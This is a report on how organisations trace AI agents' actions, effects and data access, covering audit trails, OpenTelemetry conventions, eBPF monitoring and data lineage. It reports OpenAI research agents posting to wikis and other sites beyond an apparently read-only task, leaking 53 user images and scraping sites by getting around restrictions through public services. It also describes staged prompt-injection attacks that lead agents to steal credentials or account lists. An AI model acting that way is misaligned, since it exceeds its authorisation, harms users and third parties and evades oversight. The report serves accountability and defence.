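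The names are the weakest evidence, because anyone can choose them. The Signpost (2025) quotes Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, as saying that most traffic labeled "ChatGPTBot" or "ClaudeBot" came from assorted cloud providers and not from OpenAI or Anthropic. Azure addresses don't show who ran the agents either, because Microsoft rents its servers to many customers. One of those customers could have run agents built on OpenAI's models, and those agents might have picked the same names and discussed similar tests.

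The visits and the sudden stop are stronger evidence because they point to OpenAI itself. A network address is harder to fake than a name because the visitor needs a working address to receive the page. OpenAI employees might have visited only because someone had used the company's name, but that would not explain why the posts then stopped. A prankster could have read the wiki's public server logs, noticed the visit and stopped, though this seems unlikely after thousands of posts. Overall, the evidence made OpenAI by far the most likely source. The researchers still called their conclusion an educated guess, Ars Technica reports, because they had the agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them, which only OpenAI could examine.

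Reuters also had evidence from unnamed OpenAI employees, who told its reporters that they had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI at first replied that it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not seen, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. After publication, the company confirmed that the agents were its own. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, refers to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". In the statement, OpenAI didn't name those sites, confirm the number of edits or say when it learned of them.

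The admission removes any reasonable doubt that OpenAI's agents wrote on DseWiki, but nobody outside the company can match a post to a particular run or identify the team that started the run. The researchers think OpenAI had told the agents to answer hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post to it. If so, the posts fell outside the authorised task, but OpenAI has not published the instructions.

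### From one wiki to other sites

Within hours of the Nightingale report, others began looking for the same agents elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups for Reuters. Some had found identical strings of data on DseWiki and on another site from around the same time. Others relied on similar usernames or on obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. In some cases, the investigators traced the activity to Azure.

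Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 further sites, Nightingale found 23, and a volunteer group called Swarmchasers found at least 14. All the investigators Reuters spoke to put the number above ten, and most identified a common core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners at two universities. Reuters could not verify each claim.

The link to OpenAI is weaker for these sites because much of the evidence connects them to the company only through DseWiki. A long identical string is good evidence that the same group of agents wrote on both sites, but a shared interest in Iowa's cancer statistics is much weaker evidence. If an investigator is 80% sure that the DseWiki agents wrote a post, she can be at least 80% sure that it came from OpenAI, because the company has admitted that those agents were its own. She can be slightly surer if other OpenAI agents might have written it.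 But the admission doesn't help her decide whether the DseWiki agents wrote the post. Axios reported on 10 September that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and that DseWiki was the only site OpenAI had acknowledged. The company told Reuters that its wider review had so far found nothing on the scale of its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which leaves open whether its agents wrote on the other sites.

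Searching for known names and phrases will miss agents that used ordinary names or left no text, so the resulting lists of agents may be too short even if a few entries are wrong.

A month later, the Wikimedia Foundation examined its own systems. On 5 October it reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests, according to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026). A site's operator can inspect its complete server logs, while most of the volunteers had only public traces. But even complete logs can trace a visitor only as far as its network address. OpenAI has the records from the other side of that address and has since begun searching them.

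### Identifiers that outsiders could read

Alan Chan, the lead author of the 2024 paper on visibility, proposed a remedy with other colleagues that same year in *IDs for AI Systems*. They suggest giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. They compare these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one plane and also lead to information about others of the same model. Someone affected by a malfunctioning agent could use the identifier to find out whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and his co-authors think identifiers are most warranted where agents can have large effects, such as when they make payments or contact people.

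On DseWiki, an identifier would have saved the researchers most of their detective work, provided the agents could not write it themselves. "OpenAIResearcher" was in effect an identifier that an agent had made up. A reliable one has to come from the operator's software, which would add it to every outgoing web request and sign it with a key the model cannot use. Such an identifier would have marked the agents' posts even though the agents were apparently supposed only to read. They posted by exploiting quirks in old wikis that accept edits through unusual commands, and those commands would have carried the signed identifier like any other request leaving OpenAI's network.

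The scheme depends on operators who are willing to be identified. A fraudster would leave the identifier off, and a site that refused all visitors without one would also shut out ordinary readers, whose browsers don't send one. A site could instead require an identifier only for riskier actions, such as payments or large numbers of edits. Even then, an outsider could use the identifier to trace a run only as far as the operator, which would need its own records to find the person and task behind it.

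## What an agent did: recording its actions and their effects

Once staff know which agent acted and for whom, they still have to establish what it did. Logs often do not distinguish between what the agent intended, what it requested, what the tool reported, and what changed in the system of record.

### Intention, request, response and effect

In one of the five wrong pairs in the customer merge, the agent mistook two women called Maria Keller for one customer and merged their records, C-1041 and C-1873. The women live at different addresses, but they work for the same firm and both gave its switchboard as their telephone number.

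| Stage | In this merge | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Treat the two records as one customer | What the model wrote before the call |
| Request | Merge C-1873 into C-1041 | The tool call |
| Response | "Success, 1 record merged" | The tool's reply |
| Effect | C-1041 now contains both addresses | The customer database |

The request, the response and the effect agree here, as they usually do, but staff need a separate record of each for cases where they differ.

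A tool call can report success without changing anything. Suppose the merge tool queues each job and returns "success" as soon as it accepts the job, before the merge runs. A second later, the database rejects the job because an employee has C-1041 open for editing. The agent has already received "success", so it deletes C-1873 and emails the customer. Its trace shows a successful merge, but the second address is now in neither record. A simpler case is an update to a customer number that doesn't exist. Many databases treat this as a valid command that changed zero rows, so a tool that checks only for errors will report success.

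An action can also take effect even though the trace records a failure. Suppose an agent asks an email service to send a confirmation and waits up to ten seconds for a reply. The service sends the email after two seconds, but its reply gets lost. The agent's software records a timeout, and the model treats this as a failure and requests the email again. The customer receives two emails, but anyone who counts successful calls in the trace will report only one.

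Developers can keep retries from duplicating an action by using an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request. A service that has already handled a request with that key returns the earlier result without repeating the action. But if an agent gives up after the first timeout, the record may show a failed call even though the email was sent. The record should therefore list a timeout as "outcome unknown" until someone checks the target system.

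An agent's requests can also differ from what its user intended, and a log of the requests alone won't reveal this. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks a coding agent to summarise recent bug reports and update the documentation. Hidden instructions in one report lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. Because the agent has the developer's permissions, the logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations". An investigator therefore also needs to know what the agent had just read and what it had been asked to do. Researchers have paid little attention to such investigations. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 33 present attacks, defences or benchmarks, and five deal with audits or operations.

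*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for recording a tool call, but none for what the call changed in the target system. It comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software produces as it runs. Each operation produces a "span", which has a start, an end and named fields. For a tool call, the fields cover the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, the arguments, the result, and the type of error if the call failed. A company that follows the format exactly still needs another source for the call's effects.

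### Where to capture the activity

A capture point is a place in the system where software records activity. Each of the four main capture points would produce a different record of the Keller merge.

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The comparison, the call and the reply | What the database changed |
| A gateway | The call, the identity behind it and its status | Anything that takes another route |
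| The operating system | The agent's programs, files and connections | Changes on other machines |
| The target system | The old and new contents of C-1041 | The reason, and perhaps the agent |

Developers usually start by recording actions in the agent's own software, because it already handles everything the model reads and writes. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a reusable design called the "action audit trail". The software writes one entry before each action, another after it, and another if it fails. The entries should give the parameters and the time, and link the action to the request that triggered it and to the model's reasoning. If the software crashes while waiting for the database, the entry written beforehand still records the request.

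This kind of record becomes less complete as soon as the agent starts another program. If the agent runs a script, the trace contains the command and what the script printed, but not which files the script changed. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that an agent can bypass this kind of record with a single shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system.

The main drawback is the labour involved, since developers have to add the recording to each framework (the ready-made software on which they build agents) and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work. The agents inspect a framework, propose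 a plan, write the code and check the records it produces, while engineers review the plan and the finished code.

Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a gateway, then in public preview, that logs all model calls and MCP tool calls that pass through it. Customers only have to point each agent at the gateway's address. The log includes the identity used for each call and the call's status (completed, error or denied by policy). Logging denials is useful because the target system never receives those requests and so has no record of them.

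A model gateway can also capture the requests and responses of tools that run on an employee's laptop, because each tool's result goes back to the model. But it receives them secondhand, as the agent's software passed them on. If every call has to pass through the gateway, its failure stops every agent. The prompts and responses it stores also need strict access rules.

**The operating system.** Whatever framework an agent uses, it has to go through the operating system to open a file, start a program or make a network connection. The research system AgentSight records at this level with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system when chosen events occur. It works in several steps:

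1. One set of probes reads the agent's exchanges with the model at the point where the encryption library handles them as plain text.
2. Another set records when programs start, open files and connect to the network. A filter keeps only events from the agent's program and the programs descended from it.
3. AgentSight matches model responses to these events. It uses the family tree of programs, the time between a response and an event (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and details that occur in both, such as a file name.
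4. A second language model reads the combined trace and explains anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on one server. The agent took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from three runs with AgentSight and three without, which isn't many for an agent that may take different steps each time. The second model's analysis adds further overhead.

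They also staged an attack in which a project's instructions sent the agent to a web page. A hidden prompt on the page made the agent read the system's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and reduced them to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated task. The test shows that detection is possible, but it doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm in ordinary work.

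Zheng and colleagues' claim that their matching "definitively" establishes cause and effect is too strong, because a program that the agent started earlier could open a file within half a second of an unrelated response. In the Keller merge, AgentSight would record the agent's machine connecting to the database server but not the change to C-1041, which happened on that server. It also can't help when a supplier runs the agent on its own computers, unless the supplier installs AgentSight there. It suits coding agents best, since they do much of their work in local files. OpenTelemetry has since released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool for general software.

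Only the system an agent acted on has direct evidence of the action's effect. A database can log the old and new values of each row, and an email service can record whether it delivered a message. These logs also include later edits by staff. They rarely include the reason for a change, and they may identify who made it only by the name of a shared account. Staff have to turn on detailed logging in each system, pay to store the logs and handle a different format for each one. When the system is an outside company's service, the customer can see only the history that company chooses to provide.

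If a company can record at only two points, the agent's own software and the target system are the best pair for work like the customer merge, because together they show what the agent tried to do and what changed. A gateway becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows, because staff can add recording there without changing each agent.

### The entry for one wrong merge

A useful entry lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct an action and check whether it was right. It needs the agent and the person behind it, the task and the authority for it, and then the four stages kept apart, each with its time or source. For the Kellers, the entry might look like this:

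```json
{
  "entry_id": "e-0117",
  "run_id": "run-5521",
  "pair_id": "pair-23",
  "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b3d24f6688e0a1b2c3d4e5f6",
  "span_id": "a94be0271fd3c658",
  "task": "Merge duplicate customer records",
  "agent": {
    "id": "merging-agent",
    "version": "1.4",
    "model": "example-model-3"
  },
  "authority": {
    "delegation_chain": ["anna", "merging-agent"],
    "scope": "customers:merge",
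    "human_approval": "not required"
  },
  "intention": {
    "stated_reason": "Same name and telephone number",
    "source": "model output before the call"
  },
  "request": {
    "time": "2026-10-01T08:14:07.120Z",
    "call_id": "call-088",
    "tool": "merge_customers",
    "arguments": { "keep": "C-1041", "merge_from": "C-1873" }
  },
  "response": {
    "time": "2026-10-01T08:14:07.480Z",
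    "status": "success",
    "result": "1 record merged"
  },
  "effect": {
    "time": "2026-10-01T08:14:07.310Z",
    "system": "customer-database",
    "transaction_id": "tx-90317",
    "record": "C-1041",
    "version": { "before": 7, "after": 8 },
    "addresses": {
      "before": ["12 Mill Lane"],
      "after": ["12 Mill Lane", "80 Station Road"]
    },
    "source": "database change log"
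  }
}
```

This entry records no error, so a search for failed calls would miss it. A reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the stated reason with the two addresses and asking whether a shared telephone number is enough.

The effect has a separate source because it should never be copied from the response. If the database's change log isn't available, the effect should be recorded as "unknown". The version number also helps with later repairs. If C-1041 has since reached version 9, someone has edited it after the merge.

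The email and the deletion of C-1873 each get their own entry, with the same `pair_id`. The deletion's entry has to include the deleted record, or a reference to a saved copy, because no other entry contains the full record.

Each entry has to be assembled from several sources. The agent's software supplies the intention, the request and the response; the authorisation server supplies the authority for the action; and the database supplies the effect. These pieces arrive at different times, and some may never arrive, so it is safer to save each one as it comes and assemble them in the console than to wait for a complete entry.

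### Joining the pieces with a shared identifier

The console could match the pieces by time and customer number, but this soon becomes unreliable when several agents work on the same records. A shared identifier solves the problem. In OpenTelemetry, all spans that belong to one task have the same trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and a reference to the span that caused it, so the spans form a tree that an investigator can follow from Anna's instruction to a particular merge.

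The agent's software has to pass the identifier along with each call. For the Kellers, it would send this value:

`00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6688e0a1b2c3d4e5f6-a94be0271fd3c658-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string is the trace ID, and the shorter one is the span ID of the tool call. The last two digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. A final Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal specifies that this value goes in the `traceparent` field of a message's metadata (`_meta`). A server that looks for the value under a different name will start a new trace, and the console will then show the work as two unrelated pieces.

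The receiving software has to support the identifier. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, inserts the identifier into outgoing tool calls. The toolkit has to patch the internal code of the 1.x versions of MCP's Python package so that servers running in the same process pick it up. The 2.x versions pass the identifier on without a patch.

Even then, the trail often ends at the MCP server. To connect the trail to the effect, the server has to either store the trace ID with the change, for example in a column of the database's change log, or return the transaction number so that the agent's software can save it. The email service needs something similar. This is often the slowest part of the work because each team has to update the system it owns.

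A trace ID is also weaker evidence than the signed token that carries Anna's name. Any program can copy or make up a trace ID, so it is useful for finding related entries but doesn't prove who wrote them. A third optional field, `baggage`, can carry further details, such as the name of the task. These details travel with the call, so developers should keep private information out of `baggage` when the server belongs to someone else.

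### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

A shared identifier joins the entries, but a console also needs a way to interpret their fields. One framework may store the agent's name as `agent` and another as `bot_name`. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give such fields standard names. The fields below come from the tool-call document and from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the versions the project published before moving the conventions in mid-2026.

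| Part of the Keller entry | Conventional field |
|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, with a name and version |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Tool and call | `gen_ai.tool.name` and `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Person and authority | None |
| Effect | None |

The model has two fields because the model that responds may not be the one the agent requested. A company can add its own fields for the person and the effect, but another vendor's console won't recognise them without translation.

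The default settings matter more than the names. OpenTelemetry makes the arguments and the result optional, and recommends that software leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain private data. With these defaults, the trace of the customer merge would contain 60 spans called "execute_tool merge_customers", each with a time and a call ID but no customer numbers. Someone could use this trace to find a slow tool, but not to find the Kellers.

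A company that wants the content can write it into the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in each span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the company can then set different access rules for the content. An engineer could check how long the merges took without being able to read customers' addresses.

The conventions aren't finished. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the parts on generative AI. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to its own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, the new repository still had no official release, and its conventions were labelled "Development",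 which means they may change.

Changes like these can cause errors that nobody notices. A dashboard that counts calls by `gen_ai.system` will show zero, without any warning, for an agent that uses the new field. Two agents in one company may well follow different versions, because OpenTelemetry advises existing software to keep emitting the old names until a user chooses the new ones. The conventions are still the sensible choice for a new system, since the alternative is a private set of names that no other product supports. But a company should store the version number with each record and keep the original data, so that it can translate old entries later.

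### What the AI laboratories export

A model's developer holds part of the record, and how much of it a customer can get depends on the product. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that sends traces in OpenTelemetry's format to a customer's existing monitoring tools. The beta covers the Messages API (the interface through which a customer's software calls Claude), Claude Managed Agents and the Claude software development kits. Such an export is particularly valuable for agents that Anthropic runs, because the customer can't access the machine to install its own probes.

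All three are products for developers. Employees who use a ready-made assistant in a browser also create records. OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers separate compliance interfaces for these records, from which a company's own software can collect data for audits and legal inquiries. Coding agents on employees' machines may need a third method, such as GitLab's hooks and background jobs. Records from one laboratory's agents can therefore reach the company's console by three routes, each with different fields and gaps.

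A customer therefore can't assume from a brand name that an export covers a given agent. The supplier's documentation should state which products the export includes, but products change quickly, so a direct test is more dependable. Staff can give each agent a harmless task that contains a unique phrase, such as editing a test file called "blue-heron-41", and then search the export for that phrase. They should look for the tool call, its arguments and its result as well as the conversation, because an agent's statement that it edited the file doesn't prove that it did.

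### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Yu includes this text in the action audit trail so that the record explains why the agent acted as well as what it did. An investigator who reads "same name and telephone number" in the record of the Keller merge can look for that reason in the records of the other 59 pairs and check whether any of those customers also share an employer's switchboard. Without the text, she would have to guess which details the agent compared.

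But the text may not give the real cause, as Shavit and colleagues warned. The agent might have merged the Kellers' records because they were next to each other in the list, and then produced a plausible reason. If a message hidden in a customer record had influenced the agent, its reasoning might not mention the message. An investigator who accepts a sensible explanation without checking further could miss either cause.

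She can test the explanation by changing one of the telephone numbers in a copy of the data and running the agent again. If the shared number caused the merge, the agent should stop merging the two records. An agent can act differently on the same data, so she would need to run it many times on both the original and the changed copy. If it merges the pair in 18 of 20 runs with the same number and in 17 of 20 with different ones, the shared number probably had little effect. The test requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, which is another reason to record them. It shows only how the agent tends to behave, so it can't settle why the agent merged the records in the original run.

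A model's written reasoning can also reveal an error when it doesn't match the model's actions. If the model writes that it will merge only exact duplicates and then merges two people with different addresses, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause. AgentSight's second model detected the staged attack using a related comparison, between the agent's stated goal and its actions. A match is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions may describe each step as routine. In the staged attack, the hidden prompt presented the theft as a necessary part of the build.

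The record should include the agent's reasoning, as long as it is labeled accurately. The reasoning is good evidence of what the model wrote and when, and a useful guide to where to look next. The Keller entry therefore labels the field `stated_reason` and includes the source. If the supplier provides only a summary of the reasoning, the entry should note that too. Because the text may repeat anything the agent read, including customers' addresses, it needs the same access rules as the customer database.

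## What an agent touched: the data it read and where the data went

Reading data doesn't change it, so staff must rely on records that other software kept during the run to find out what an agent read. The risk that an agent will reveal sensitive information extends beyond AI laboratories. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) quotes Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce, who finds it plausible that an ordinary instruction from a business user could lead an agent to do this.

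### Five meanings of "touched"

Someone who says that an agent "touched" a customer's data may mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | In the customer merge | Record that can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable: the agent could have opened the data | All customer records, including billing details | The agent's effective permissions at the time of the run |
| Retrieved: a search or file request returned the data | 2,000 records, without billing details | The tool's results, or the database's log of reads |
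| In context: the data became part of the model's input | The same 2,000 records | A stored copy of each request to the model |
| Influential: the data shaped an output | At least the 120 records in the 60 pairs | None directly |
| Sent out: the data left the organisation | The addresses in 60 emails | The content and destination of outgoing traffic |

An agent can retrieve data that never enters the model's context, the text the model receives as input. For example, the agent's software may cut a long customer file to a few lines before passing it to the model. Data can also leave the company without entering the context. If the agent writes a script that uploads the whole customer table, the model receives only the message "upload complete", so a complete copy of the model's inputs would contain no customer data.

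The records in the table also have weaknesses. Permissions change, so today's list may not show what the agent could reach last month. Many databases log the text of a query but not the rows it returned. If staff repeat the merging agent's query after the run, they get 1,940 records, because the agent has deleted 60. A network log may show where an encrypted upload went and how large it was, but not what it contained.

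People easily forget that if the language model runs on a supplier's computers, all 2,000 records left the company as soon as they entered the model's context. The company presumably agreed to this in its contract, so a useful log shows where each transfer went and whether the company had approved it.

The quality of these records determines how many customers the company has to worry about. If it only knows the agent's permissions, it must assume that the agent exposed every customer's data, but if it also has the text of the emails and a list of the wrong pairs, it can narrow the improper disclosures to five.

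### Why influence is the hardest to prove

A language model computes each word of its output from everything in its context, and an ordinary trace doesn't show how much each part contributed. If an address from a customer record appears in an email, the match is good evidence of where the address came from. But data can influence an agent without any of its words appearing in the result. Suppose a third customer's record includes a note that people at the Kellers' firm often register twice. The agent might merge the two women's records because of that note, yet neither the merged record nor the email would contain any of it, and the agent's written reasoning might not mention it.

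An investigator could check the note with the rerun test used for the telephone numbers, but the test doesn't work as a general search. Testing each of the 2,000 records 20 times would take 40,000 runs and could still miss the cause, because if two records contained the same note, removing either one alone might change nothing.

Data read in one run can also influence later runs. Chen and colleagues include memory, a store of information that an agent keeps between tasks, among the defining parts of the agents they study. An agent might save a summary of the customer notes in October and use it in December. The trace of the December run would contain the summary but perhaps not the original notes.

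### Finding the five emails with labels

Data lineage is a record of where data came from and what became of it. One way to keep this record is to label each piece of data when an agent reads it, and to copy the label to whatever the agent makes from that data.

1. The agent retrieves both records. Its software labels "12 Mill Lane" with C-1041 and "80 Station Road" with C-1873.
2. The merge puts both addresses into C-1041. Each address keeps its own label, so the database still has evidence that "80 Station Road" came from the other record.
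3. The email tool fills in a confirmation from the merged record. The email gets the labels of everything in it, C-1041 and C-1873.
4. The software repeats this for all 60 pairs and stores the labels with the emails.

A search for emails that contain data from a record other than the recipient's own returns all 60, because every email lists addresses from two records. In 55 cases both records belong to the same person, so the email disclosed nothing to a stranger. To separate those 55 from the other five, someone still has to find out who owns each record, perhaps by checking signed contracts or calling the customers.

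Once staff have done so, the rest can be automated. Let *L(e)* be the set of records whose addresses appear in email *e*, and *r(e)* the person who received it. The email disclosed a stranger's address if *L(e)* contains a record *c* for which owner(*c*) ≠ *r(e)*. The Kellers' email meets this condition because its recipient is the Maria Keller of Mill Lane, and C-1873 belongs to the other Maria Keller. A search for such emails returns this one and four others. It also shows whose address each one disclosed, which the company needs to know because that person, not the recipient, was harmed.

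In this small case, the `pair_id` in the audit trail would lead to the same five emails. Labels are more useful when the data travels further. Suppose another agent exports the customer list to a printing company a week later. That run has no connection to `pair-23`, but if the database still stores the label with "80 Station Road", staff can see that the export repeated an address from a wrong merge. This works only if the label is attached to the address itself. If the software labels whole records, the address becomes part of C-1041 at the merge and its origin is lost.

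### Why labels spread, and how to limit them

In the example, ordinary code copied the addresses into the email. If the model writes the email itself, the software can't tell which records in the context the model used. The cautious rule is to give the output the labels of everything in the context. After the agent has read all 2,000 records, each email would get 2,000 labels, making 120,000 links between emails and records, although the addresses came from only 120 records. The merged records would get the same labels, and so would anything a later agent wrote after reading one of them. Through this spread, which security researchers call "label creep", nearly everything in the company would soon be marked as containing nearly everyone's data.

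The simplest remedy is to give the model less to copy. The merging agent could output only the two record numbers, and ordinary code could merge the records and fill in the email. Any record in the context might still influence which pair the agent chose, but the company would know exactly which record each address came from. The company could also use a conventional program to pick out likely duplicates and start a fresh model call for each pair, so that each context contained at most two records. This would require more model calls, and the agent would never consider a pair that the program missed.

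*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can keep a tool's result out of the model's context. It stores the result as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, which receives the content with its labels. This suits an agent that forwards a document, but an agent that has to compare two customers needs to read at least some of their details.

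Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels, as Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) propose in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. This produces much shorter lists of labels, but because the influence is estimated, a missing label is weaker evidence than one that follows from exact copying.

Some labels are correct but not useful. The agent's final report, "60 pairs merged", depends on all 2,000 records but reveals nothing about any customer. A person or a fixed rule can remove such labels, a step security engineers call declassification. The audit trail should record each removal as its own entry, because a mistaken removal would hide a real disclosure.

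### Provenance models: W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

A company that tracks lineage across several systems needs a common way to write it down. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. It has three basic types: entities, such as a document or a record; activities, which use entities and produce new ones; and agents, which bear responsibility for activities. An "agent" in PROV can be a person, an organisation or any kind of software. In simplified notation, part of the Keller case would look like this:

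```
used(merge-23, C-1041-version-7)
used(merge-23, C-1873)
wasGeneratedBy(C-1041-version-8, merge-23)
used(send-23, C-1041-version-8)
wasGeneratedBy(email-23, send-23)
wasAssociatedWith(merge-23, merging-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(merging-agent, anna)
```

An investigator can start at the email and follow the statements back through the merge to C-1873, then to the agent and to Anna. PROV has a separate statement, `wasDerivedFrom`, to record that an earlier entity contributed to a later one. Software may not infer this statement just because an activity used one entity and produced the other. PROV therefore distinguishes data that was available to a step from data that shaped its result.

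PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls are activities, and prompts and responses are entities. This puts a model's response in the same graph as the data that went into the prompt and the later steps that used the response. The extension is designed for scientific workflows, where one agent's wrong answer can become the input to another's decision. The paper's example is a 3D-printing process.

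PROV-AGENT's structure would also suit a company's customer data. It would be particularly good at finding everything affected by a known error, such as later exports that used the merged Keller record. But if 2,000 records went into one prompt, the graph would link the response to that prompt without showing which record influenced it.

### A file read without the expected audit entry

All these methods assume that the software records each read. In August 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that this did not always happen. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could summarise a file without the audit log containing the expected reference to that file. A later search of the log for everyone who had accessed the file could have missed an employee who obtained its contents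 through Copilot.

Microsoft classified the problem as "important" and fixed it that month. Korman says the company told him it would neither publish a formal vulnerability notice nor inform customers, because the fix reached them automatically. That policy is reasonable for a flaw that customers would otherwise have to patch, but poor for an audit log, because the fix doesn't restore entries missing from earlier months. A customer who had used the log to decide that a departing employee never opened a certain file would have had reason to check again.

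A similar gap can occur with any assistant that answers from a search index. The index holds a copy of the file's text, so the assistant may never open the original, and the file store then has no read to log. The organisation also needs to log what the assistant reads, either at the index or at the model's input.

### The 53 images

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, but said it could not tell whose data it was. The disclosure came in a 25 September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The agents sent the data before OpenAI introduced new safeguards, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting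 sites.

The links were unlisted. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* explains that this means the images were on publicly accessible services but not necessarily displayed or indexed there. The hosts had removed most of the images by the time of the announcement, but this wouldn't delete any copies people had already made.

The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on consumers' data. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* says the users agreed to this, but Mills reports more precisely that they had not opted out. OpenAI excludes business data unless an administrator opts in. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) report in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI first removes metadata, names and other contact information, but three people familiar with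 its practices told them that identifying details can remain. A photograph of a passport would still identify its owner without metadata.

OpenAI did not notify the users. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who provided them. Infostart's *Itt a baj, az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája privát felhasználói képeket töltött fel* (2026) gives a stronger version, in which OpenAI said the link to the accounts could not be restored. A company can change its policy after a leak, but that would not help if it had already destroyed the link.

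Outsiders also can't judge how serious the leak was, because OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when its agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people. It didn't explain how it knew that users had supplied them, either. The images may have kept a label for the training collection after losing the labels for individual users. That label would be enough to trace an image to ChatGPT, but not to a specific person.

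Anonymisation therefore protects users until there is a leak, and then prevents the company from warning them. A company could instead replace each user's name with a code and keep the list matching codes to names under separate control, opening it only after a leak. But anyone who obtained that list could identify every user in the collection, so this would create a new risk for millions of people to help a few dozen.

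A less intrusive option would be to let users submit their original images, which software could compare with the leaked ones without using account records. This would help only people who had heard of the leak and kept the image, and they would have to trust OpenAI with it again.

### What public records show about 55 websites

The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security investigated OpenAI's agents using only public data, without access to internal records. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes the 48-hour investigation, which covered activity between March and September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security counted 55 targeted websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic, and that most of the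 data the agents collected was public.

The investigators could see as much as they did because the agents got around their restrictions by having public web services open pages for them. One of these services publishes a report on each page it visits, and the agents read the results there. Some reports were still online, and web archives held copies of other requests.

The quality of this evidence varied by site. For the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the investigators could reconstruct a program that opened a workbook of monthly prescription data, read 12 values from each matching row and calculated their average. They could therefore identify the data, which was public as far as they knew. The agents had reached it through a system meant for testing. On a US Department of Education site, the investigators found requests designed to make a database return more rows than it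 should, but they did not confirm that any had succeeded. On the climate site Climate Reanalyzer, they found attempts to open files that might have held non-public information, but no evidence that the attempts had succeeded.

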